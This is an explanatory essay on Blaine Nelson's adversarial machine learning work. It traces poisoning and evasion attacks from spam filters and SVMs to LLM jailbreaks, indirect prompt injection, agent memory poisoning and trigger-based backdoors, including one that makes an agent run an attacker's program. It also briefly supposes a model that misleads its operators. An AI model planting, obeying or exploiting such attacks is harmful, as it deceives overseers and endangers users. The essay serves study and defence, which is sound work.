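# Blaine Nelson's early research on attacking machine learning, and what AI safety and red-teaming took from it

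## Nelson's career and the 2006 classification of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can deliberately mislead learning systems and how to defend those systems. Computer scientist Blaine Nelson was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he and four co-authors wrote a 2006 paper classifying these attacks. He then worked with researchers from Cagliari and Tübingen on two much-cited attacks, one on training data (2012) and one on trained models (2013). In 2023 he co-authored a method that automatically finds jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model produce content its safety training should make it refuse. The 2012 and 2013 attacks clearly fit the 2006 classification, while jailbreaks fit it less well.

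### Learning from examples

Take a spam filter. Its makers gather some thousands of emails, and someone labels each one as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one that does best on those emails. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search as

$$f^* = \operatorname{argmin}_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

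where $x_i$ is an email, $y_i$ its label, $F$ the family of rules, and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty that is zero when the rule's answer matches the label. The search is called training. The rule that comes out of it is a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes.

A spam filter that makes few errors on its training set is useful only if future mail resembles that set. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that training data and future data come from the same distribution. It often fails for ordinary reasons, such as people changing jobs or banks and receiving different mail. It fails much worse when spammers can see which messages get through and rewrite the rest, or when the filter retrains every week on mail that spammers partly wrote. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues called coping with violations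 of stationarity the crux of secure learning.

### From a virus detector to a taxonomy

Nelson earned his first degree at the University of South Carolina in 2003, then a master's in 2005 and a doctorate in 2010, both at Berkeley. According to *Blaine Nelson*, his author page at the networking company Cisco, he held a Humboldt fellowship at Tübingen from 2011 to 2013 and a postdoctoral post at Potsdam from 2013 to 2014. He then worked at Google, in the fraud detection group from 2014 to 2016 and on the counter-abuse team from 2016 to 2021, where he built a large-scale machine learning workflow system. In April 2021 he joined Robust Intelligence, a start-up that helped companies find weaknesses in their models. Cisco (2026) lists Robust Intelligence among its acquisitions, and Nelson became an engineering architect at Cisco, looking for flaws in learned models and building protections against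 them.

In Robust Intelligence's 2021 interview *Blaine Nelson*, Nelson traced the 2006 paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* to his second year of graduate school. He and some colleagues had been working on a detector that used basic statistics about email to decide whether a message carried a virus. He called it "a very naive project" and said it was "pretty clear that you could break the thing pretty easily". He was also taking a class in computer security and machine learning, and a classmate suggested a project that combined the two by developing a framework for working out how secure a learning algorithm is. That project became the paper, whose one mathematical model draws on Nelson's 2005 master's thesis about virus detection.

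Fifteen years later he still had the same worry. There is "a lot of alchemy" in machine learning, he told the interviewer. A model improves when it gets more data, but it is often hard to tell what it learned or where it is vulnerable, and people rely on the technology "as a type of magic". (The interview appeared on the website of an employer that sold a remedy for this, which is a reason to discount the enthusiasm, though hardly the complaint.)

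### Three axes, eight attacks

Barreno and colleagues describe any attack by three properties.

Influence describes whether the attacker changes what the model learns. A causative attack does this by tampering with the training data, which is now usually called poisoning. An exploratory attack probes or exploits the finished model without affecting its training. Its main form is evasion, which means altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, feeding strange traffic to a network intrusion detector while it is learning what counts as normal is a causative attack, and rewriting an exploit until the finished detector lets it through is an exploratory one.

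The second axis, security violation, is the kind of damage an attack does. In an integrity violation, harmful inputs pass as harmless, as when a virus gets through a mail scanner. An availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. For example, a mail filter might discard so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off.

In the 2006 classification, specificity is a continuous spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. A spammer who needs a particular advertisement to arrive is near the targeted end, while one who has fifty variants and is content if any of them arrives is closer to the indiscriminate end.

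The three axes have two options each, which makes eight types of attack. Barreno and colleagues gave the examples below in 2010 for a filter that learns from the words in messages.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam | Mis-train it to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train it to pass any of several spams | Mis-train it to block normal mail broadly |
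| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one person's inbox with replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the top left cell's example, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends innocent-looking mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If it retrains on the innocent-looking message as legitimate, it learns to admit the spam too.

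The scheme is weakest in the bottom right of the table, which covers exploratory availability attacks. The 2006 table has eight cells but only seven descriptions. In the 2010 example, an attacker sends spam with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack works even if the filter makes no mistakes. The authors conceded that exploratory availability attacks on learning components were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training can find easier ways to do it.

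Most of the individual attacks were not new either, as the 2006 paper acknowledges. Michael Kearns and Ming Li had already proved that, in general, a learner cannot guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ once an attacker controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training data. An attacker who controls about 9% of the data can therefore prevent a guarantee of 10% error. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had reverse-engineered spam filters in 2005. The Berkeley group added a common classification for comparing such results.

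They also put a price on one of the eight types. Their model detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the data it has seen, treats everything inside as normal, and retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker wants one particular intrusion, at first outside the sphere, to end up inside it. The best strategy is to plant points on the edge of the sphere nearest the goal. The detector accepts them, and each one drags the average a little further that way, while all the older points act as ballast. If $N$ legitimate points hold the sphere in place at the start, moving it by $D$ radii takes at least

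$$M \geq N\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

planted points. With 1,000 legitimate points, a shift of one radius costs about 1,700 planted points and a shift of three radii about 19,000. The attacker in this model knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data, so the bound is a worst case, and the authors chose the detector because they could analyse it exactly, not because anyone would deploy it. Still, it turns "can machine learning be secure?" into a question with a numerical answer: how much data must the attacker control?

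### The 2010 and 2011 revisions

The 2010 paper recast the taxonomy as a game. The defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses how to shape the data the trained model will receive and, in a causative attack, the training data too. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine which errors have a high cost. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, following the usual security principle that it is safer to overestimate an opponent. They placed ten earlier works in their table and tried the scheme on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter.

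They also considered only classifiers with two classes, harmful and benign, and left anything more complex to future work. This was sensible in 2010, but it causes most of the problems discussed below.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph, Nelson and two colleagues added a third security violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information. They defined adversarial machine learning as the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent. They also made explicit that an attacker who poisons the training data can choose the later inputs too, and coordinate the two, which the 2010 game already allowed.

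### Five modern cases

The obvious taxonomy to compare with the 2006 classification is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as language models.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Backdoors fit the Berkeley scheme well. The attacker poisons the training data and later presents the trigger, which is the coordination Huang and colleagues described, and the aim is usually an integrity violation. Backdoors are slightly harder to classify by specificity, because the trigger is very particular but may work on any input that contains it. The 2010 survey also describes something like a backdoor in reverse, the "red herring"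 attack on a virus detector. The attacker puts a meaningless feature into all the malicious training examples, the detector learns to require that feature, and the attacker then leaves it out.

A jailbreak doesn't alter the model's training, so it is exploratory. If we treat a language model as sorting requests into those it answers and those it refuses, a successful jailbreak is also an integrity violation, because a harmful input passed as harmless. This reading works but leaves out a lot. The model's output is text, and a vague, half-useful answer to a dangerous question fits neither class. The victim is also different, since spam harms the person whose filter failed, while a jailbreak gives the model's own user what he asked for and any harm falls on other people. Vassilev and colleagues added a separate category for this sort of harm, misuse violations, and listed only prompt injection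 under it.

An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by browsing or running commands. Suppose an agent visits a web page and follows invisible text telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and its index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy, so the 2011 paper's categories of violation still cover much of the harm. The attack also fits "exploratory" on the influence axis. But the model has followed instructions in text it should only have read, which is different from misclassifying an input in the 2011 paper's sense. The scheme can't express that difference because it was built for classifiers, which don't take instructions from their inputs.

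A false entry in an agent's memory is harder to place on the influence axis than any other case. Some agents keep notes between sessions and consult them later. An attacker can add a note with the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the agent will act on it the next week, after the attacker has gone. Under the 2006 definition the attack is exploratory, because it changes neither the training data nor the numerical weights set in training. But it resembles a causative attack in that an old input changes later behaviour. Its effect is closer to what Barreno and colleagues warned about in online learners, which keep training as data arrive, so an adversary can shape them gradually. The axis depends on a distinction between learning and use, which is less clear for an agent with a memory. NIST's index also has no separate class for agent memory.

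The fifth case, a model that misbehaves with no attacker present, falls outside the 2006 classification. Nelson has written about a related case. In Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, posted in May 2024, he compared the language model Llama-2-7B with three variants that Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, for work in biomedicine, finance and law. The team put 250 jailbreak queries to each model and rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 4. The original model scored above 1 in 1.6% of its responses, and the variants did so in 26.4% to 27.6%. (The post's "22 times more likely" is a ratio of odds; the frequency rose about seventeenfold.) Nelson hypothesizes that safety training makes harmful answers less probable without removing them from the model, so any later training can shift those probabilities.

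This kind of fine-tuning is done without malicious intent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) puts the word "attack" in quotation marks when describing the same effect, and says that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a less safe model. But somebody had to write the jailbreaks in Nelson's test, and that half of the episode is an ordinary exploratory attack on a model whose owner had weakened it by accident.

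The 2010 game does not account for a model that misleads its operators, with no jailbreaker involved, because its training happened to reward that. The game's two players are an attacker and a defender, and the model is the product of the defender's procedure. Casting the model as the attacker fits poorly, because the attacker moves by choosing data and this model need not choose any. The Berkeley researchers knew that learning can go wrong without an attacker. They cite a 2003 study by Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan, who showed that quirks in a standard dataset could lead intrusion detectors to separate hostile from normal traffic by irrelevant artifacts. As security researchers, they reasonably treat this as something to fix so that attackers cannot use it. NIST also excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use. This is the framework's largest gap for AI safety, where the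 model's own behaviour is often the main worry.

### What would count as influence

The NIST taxonomy appears to derive from the Berkeley one. Its goals for attacks on predictive AI are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, the same three violations as in 2011. It replaces causative and exploratory attacks with training-time and deployment-time attacks. Specificity, an axis in the Berkeley taxonomy, is now only a label on one kind of poisoning, and NIST adds dimensions for the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.

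But resemblance is weak evidence of descent, and two words help to keep the claims apart. Anticipation means that earlier work contained a similar idea. Influence means that later authors demonstrably drew on it. Four kinds of evidence bear on influence:

- Citation is the most direct, though authors sometimes cite out of courtesy.
- Reused vocabulary counts for more when the words are unusual.
- A reused method, such as the same algorithm or experimental design, is strong evidence if independent invention is unlikely.
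- Shared people or meetings show only that an idea had a chance to travel.

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues cites none of the three Berkeley taxonomy papers. For earlier frameworks, it cites a 2018 survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli and work by Octavian Suciu and colleagues. But it does cite several papers in which Nelson and co-authors present particular attacks, including those of 2012, 2013 and 2023, and it dates the first poisoning attacks to worm detection in 2006 and the Berkeley group's spam-filter work in 2008. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence, because "integrity" and "availability" were standard terms in computer security long before anyone applied them to machine learning.

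The people overlap considerably. Biggio was Nelson's co-author on both the 2012 and the 2013 attack, and Roli on the second. Cisco announced that it had co-authored the 2025 NIST update, and Hyrum Anderson, one of the Cisco employees on the title page, had been chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, according to Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts*. Nelson also twice co-chaired the field's AISec workshop and helped run a 2012 seminar on machine learning for computer security at Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre. The taxonomy could have reached NIST by many routes, of which the Biggio and Roli survey is the most likely. The NIST document itself establishes only that it uses Nelson's attacks.

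In their brief section on exploratory availability attacks, Barreno and colleagues noted that some spam filters run slow image processing on attachments, so an attacker could delay or even block mail by sending many emails with images. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which exhaust a model through queries alone, as a recent development for neural networks. The idea of overloading the learning component had appeared in print by 2010, but the NIST entry doesn't connect the later attacks to it.

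## Poisoning, from spam filters to language models

### The price of moving a sphere

The 2006 bound on attacks against the sphere detector has a short derivation, which also shows how clean data protects a learner. Suppose the detector already holds $n$ points. A planted point on the edge of the sphere lies one radius from the average, so it moves the average by $1/(n+1)$ of a radius. If the detector starts with $N$ legitimate points and retrains after each of $M$ planted ones, the total shift in radii is

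$$D = \frac{1}{N+1} + \frac{1}{N+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+M} \leq \ln\frac{N+M}{N}$$

and solving for $M$ gives the bound, $M \geq N(e^{D}-1)$. With 1,000 legitimate points, a shift of two radii takes about 6,389 planted points. Rushing doesn't help. An attacker who plants everything before a single retraining moves the sphere by $M/(N+M)$ radii, which stays below one however large $M$ is. Barreno and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a trade between planted points and rounds of retraining.

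To produce a given shift, an attacker must plant points in a fixed ratio to the legitimate ones, so doubling the legitimate data doubles the number they must plant. A shift of one radius requires the attacker to supply 63% of the detector's final data. If every learner worked like this, an attacker would always need to control a certain percentage of the data, and a big enough dataset would be a good defence. Spam filters come fairly close to this, but language models often don't.

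### A hundred emails against SpamBayes

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They considered an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on everyone's mail. They assumed that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers. They also assumed that the filter always learns the attack messages as spam, which is easy to ensure because the messages are spam.

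SpamBayes gives every word a score. If a share $a$ of the spam and a share $b$ of the legitimate mail contain the word, its raw score is $a/(a+b)$, which runs from 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail to 1 for a word found only in spam. The filter then pulls the score towards a preset value, strongly for words it has rarely seen and hardly at all for common ones. Finally, it combines the scores of the most telling words in a message to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

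A word that occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate emails and none of 5,000 spam emails, perhaps a client's surname, has a raw spam score of 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails containing the surname to the training set, the score rises to about 0.91. An attacker who doesn't know the surname can instead send emails containing every word in the language, which is called a dictionary attack. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and a stronger one used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and his coauthors thought most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter.

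This is the best possible attack under their assumptions, even though it looks crude. Changing one word's score does not affect any other word's, and raising a score never makes a message look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word.

Nelson and colleagues qualified the 1% figure themselves. At 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as the entire original dataset, so the attacker had written about 86% of the training text. They argued that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens, which is reasonable for a person looking at an inbox but less so for a program that checks message length.

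They also tested a focused attack, which aims to make the filter block one particular legitimate email. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to go missing might send the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. They added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages and tested the attack on 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

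### Testing each email before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues then tried two defences. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures an email's effect on the filter before admitting it to the training set. The defender trains the filter on 20 random messages, with and without the suspect email, and compares the mistakes on 50 others, averaging over five draws. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these numbers caught every dictionary email without a false alarm, though the trial used only 120 ordinary spam messages.

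RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. The paper's explanation was that a focused attack harms an email that hasn't arrived yet, so a test on existing mail may show no harm. This observation was far-sighted because it applies to any attack that takes effect only on a particular future input.

The other defence used the data to recalculate the filter's cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even when 1% of the emails were attacks, the filter marked nearly all the spam as "unsure".

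### Moving one point

The dictionary attack needs no calculation, but in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) worked out how much damage a calculated attack could do. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary, so a single well-placed example can shift it considerably.

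The attack nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one is the victim's ordinary training. In the outer one, the attacker moves a planted example $x_c$, with a chosen label $y_c$, so that the retrained model does as badly as possible on $m$ separate validation examples:

$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big), \qquad f_{x_c} = \text{the SVM trained on } D \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\}$$

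Here $D$ is the clean training set and each label $y_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The sum penalises validation examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

Every move of $x_c$ also changes $f_{x_c}$, which complicates the search for the best position. Biggio and colleagues handled this by using a known set of equations that a trained SVM satisfies. As long as the same examples determine the boundary, a tiny movement of the planted point changes the solution smoothly, and differentiating the equations gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, updates the SVM, and repeats until the error stops rising. The error surface has many peaks, so the method can stop at one that isn't the highest.

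They tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), training each classifier on 100 images. For the first pair, the planted image began as a real 7 labelled "1", and the attack gradually straightened its lower stroke until it looked rather like a 1. In the runs they show, that single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the same mislabelled image did before the attack altered it. Results varied considerably between runs, which they attributed to the small datasets.

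The attacker in this experiment knows the victim's training data, which the paper calls "generally, an unrealistic assumption". A real attacker could collect a substitute dataset from the same source, and the paper cites the 2008 spam work as an example. It also names the assumption that the attacker controls the labels as an important practical limitation, because a spammer can send any message but can't make the recipient mark it as legitimate. The paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award in 2022.

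In both papers, the attacker contributed about 1% of the training examples. The 2008 attack used 101 emails and required knowing only the victim's language. The 2012 attack used one image, but the attacker had to know the whole training set.

### Backdoors and 250 documents

The dictionary and SVM attacks make a model worse in ways its owner can notice, but a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier that worked normally except that it mistook stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs. A focused attack on a spam filter is also selective, but it targets an email that someone else will send, whereas a backdoor attacker supplies both the poisoned training data and the trigger.

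Language models are an obvious target because their makers train them on text from the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, often 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous number of pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights adjusted during training). In the main comparison, they trained the larger models on proportionally more clean text.

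Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

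Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 101 Usenet emails in the 2008 attack contained about nine million words, so the attack on a desktop spam filter used about twenty times as much text as the attack on a 13-billion-parameter model.

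The language-model attack's method, though, is much closer to the spam attack's than to the SVM attack's. The attackers made the poison with a template and a random number generator, without calculating where it would do the most harm or needing to know the rest of the training data. The 2012 SVM method needs an updated model after every small step, which is manageable with 100 images but impractical with a large language model. Language models also remove the obstacle that worried Biggio and colleagues, because a model in pretraining learns to predict the next token. The text therefore provides its own labels, and whoever writes a document controls them.

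The optimised approach has at least one counterpart. Souly and colleagues describe work by Wassim Bouaziz and others, who used gradients to craft poison that teaches a model to respond to a prompt that never appears in the training data.

### A percentage or a count

The way the spam filter scores words may explain why the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, can matter. To make the client's surname look like spam, the attack has to outweigh the legitimate emails that contain it, so ten times as much mail would require ten times as many attack emails. But a word that no legitimate email contains gets a raw score of 1 from the first spam that includes it, and the weight the filter gives that score depends only on how many times the word has appeared. This didn't help Nelson and colleagues, because their attacker wanted to spoil words that people use in legitimate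 email. A backdoor trigger, however, is an unused word, so clean data contains no evidence against it. Neural networks don't keep word counts, so this is an analogy, but it fits the 2025 result well.

Anthropic warned in its own account of the study that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The clearest test so far came a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each through clean post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a usable agent.

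The trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic". When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate for a single attempt was about 51%. With 250 poisoned documents, the rate was zero at every model size tested.

| Attack | Poison | Share of the training data | Effect |
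|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, dictionary attack | 101 emails | About 1% of messages | 36% of legitimate mail misjudged |
| Biggio and colleagues, SVM attack | 1 image | About 1% of images | Error up from 2–5% to 15–20% |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens at 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, agent backdoor | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | Malicious command on 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |

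The figure of 250 therefore applies to one very simple behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' smaller runs, the success rate didn't neatly track either the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the data. With a rare character string as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models, while the share of poison fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%. These were single runs, so some of this variation is probably noise.

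General damage still seems to depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where the exponent $a$ is not a whole number and changes with model size and training time. This is the language-model counterpart of the dictionary attack, in which poisoned and clean data have conflicting effects on the same predictions.

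Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

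Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether German goes with number lists or with Michael, and training favours the lists. The clean lists rule out the lists as the trigger, leaving only the name. Extra clean data made the sphere model's centre harder to shift, whereas here it helps the model learn which feature is the trigger.

The best single measure for a defender therefore depends on the attacker's goal. The number of poisoned examples is the safer guide for a simple trigger, and their percentage of the training data is safer for overall quality. Neither is reliable yet for complicated behaviour. As Anthropic points out, the attacker's main difficulty is getting into the training data at all, because someone who can guarantee that one page is included can simply make the page longer. Getting in may not be very hard either. According to *From AI-Generated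 Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60, which would affect about 40,000 images.

### What later training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to survive later training. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training largely removed the German-switching backdoor, in one case bringing its success rate close to zero. But that training consisted of German questions with English answers, which targets the planted behaviour directly, and a real defender wouldn't know what to target. Hu and colleagues used general post-training instead, and their backdoor survived almost unchanged.

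The evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, larger models kept the backdoor better. Victoria Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted messages in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a trigger that never appears in later training.

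RONI would not solve the problem. Retraining a language model with and without each document would take too much computation, and a test on ordinary text would miss the damage, which appears only with the trigger. Nelson and colleagues found the same weakness in 2008. Clarke and colleagues add that a batch of poison can look harmless when a defender tests it alone but create a backdoor in the full training mixture. Hu and colleagues put more weight on controlling what the finished agent does, by isolating it, limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

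### Citations and shared people

The early work clearly anticipated parts of this, but direct influence is harder to show. The 2012 paper cites both the 2006 taxonomy and the 2008 spam attack, and Halder and colleagues cite the 2012 paper as early work on poisoning. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues cite anything by Barreno, Nelson or Biggio. Both cite a 2017 paper by Xinyun Chen and others for backdoors, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for the feasibility of poisoning web data.

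That 2023 paper connects the two groups. Carlini organised a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl with Biggio, Pavel Laskov and Konrad Rieck, and the seminar's listed results include the paper. Biggio and Laskov had written the 2012 attack with Nelson, and Biggio and Roli had warned about poisoned shared datasets in their 2018 survey. Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, where Nelson then worked, co-wrote the 2023 paper. Carlini later advised the 250-document study and co-wrote the one on agents. The language-model researchers therefore had ample opportunity to learn of the older ideas, but neither of those two papers credits them.

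## Evasion, adversarial examples and the question of who came first

Many attackers cannot control a model's training data, so they must rely on evasion instead of poisoning. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented a general method for evasion in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, at a conference in Prague that September. Nelson was the fourth of eight authors.

Two of the others, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, had recently built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to get past it themselves. When the detector used a nonlinear SVM, whose boundary can curve, their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli, who tell this story in *Wild Patterns* (2018), their history and survey of the field, thought the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple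 for nonlinear ones, so they adapted an approach they had used on linear classifiers in 2010. The central idea therefore probably came from Cagliari rather than from Nelson.

### Lowering the score

Many classifiers calculate a score before assigning a label. Suppose a positive score means "malicious" and a negative one "legitimate". The gradient shows how much the score would change if the attacker slightly changed any one feature of the input. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

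Here is an invented example. A PDF detector counts a file's scripts ($S$), its "Linearized" keywords ($L$), which mark files laid out for fast viewing on the web, and its page-layout keywords ($P$). Its score is

$$g = 1.5\,S - 0.5\,L - 0.2\,P - 0.4$$

A malicious file with two scripts, no "Linearized" keyword and one page-layout keyword scores 2.4. The attacker needs the scripts but can easily add harmless keywords. Each added "Linearized" lowers the score by 0.5, and each page-layout keyword lowers it by 0.2, so the attacker adds "Linearized". Adding it five times brings the score to −0.1, and the file passes.

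An attacker who can afford ten changes shouldn't stop at five. The detector's owner could catch the file at −0.1 by moving the cut-off slightly, whereas ten added keywords bring the score down to −2.6. Biggio and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest score within a budget:

$$x^* = \operatorname{argmin}_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original file, $d$ measures how far the altered file is from it, and $d_{\max}$ is the most the attacker can change. For PDFs, $d$ is the number of added keywords.

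With a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding one keyword until it reaches a cap, then moves to the next best. Nilesh Dalvi and others in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, had already shown that changing a few heavily weighted words could get spam past a linear filter. The 2013 method also works when the boundary curves, as long as the attacker can calculate a gradient. If a step changes the input more than allowed, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. Keyword counts must be whole numbers, so at each step the algorithm picks the allowed change that best matches the direction of the gradient.

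### Staying near legitimate files

Following the gradient can lead to places where the classifier has seen no training data. Its scores there are more or less arbitrary, and the attack can get stuck while the score is still positive. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to legitimate samples:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

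The $x_i$ are $n$ legitimate samples. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to one of them and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $h$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance counts relative to a low score, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain attack. They called this the mimicry term, after an older trick of disguising hostile network traffic as normal traffic. It usually requires more changes, because the route is less direct, but it can free the attack when it gets stuck.

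They also considered an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses and what type of algorithm it is, but not its training data or learned weights. The attacker collects similar files, submits them to the classifier, records its verdicts, and uses both to train a surrogate model that imitates it. The attacker then follows the surrogate's gradient, hoping the result will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the real classifier.

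### Digits and PDF files

In the first experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 that it had classified correctly. They limited the total change in brightness to about 2.5% of the maximum possible for an image of that size. The plain attack produced a 3 that looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably called it a 7. With the mimicry term, the image became a visible mixture of the two digits.

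For the PDF tests, they used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. They trained on a random half of the files and tested on the rest, repeating this for five random splits. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because deleting an object can corrupt a PDF. They set each detector's cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files.

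The linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords, while nonlinear SVMs withstood somewhat more. Attacks using a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the surrogate used the same features and type of algorithm as the target, and its training files came from the same collection.

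The neural networks, each with one hidden layer, at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs. The formula for their gradient suggests why. It contains the factor $g(1-g)$, where $g$ is now the network's output, between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.25 when $g$ is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when $g$ is 0.999 and the file is classified as malicious with near certainty. The plain attack therefore had almost no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps, or never started. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack another direction to move in and made the networks much easier to evade.

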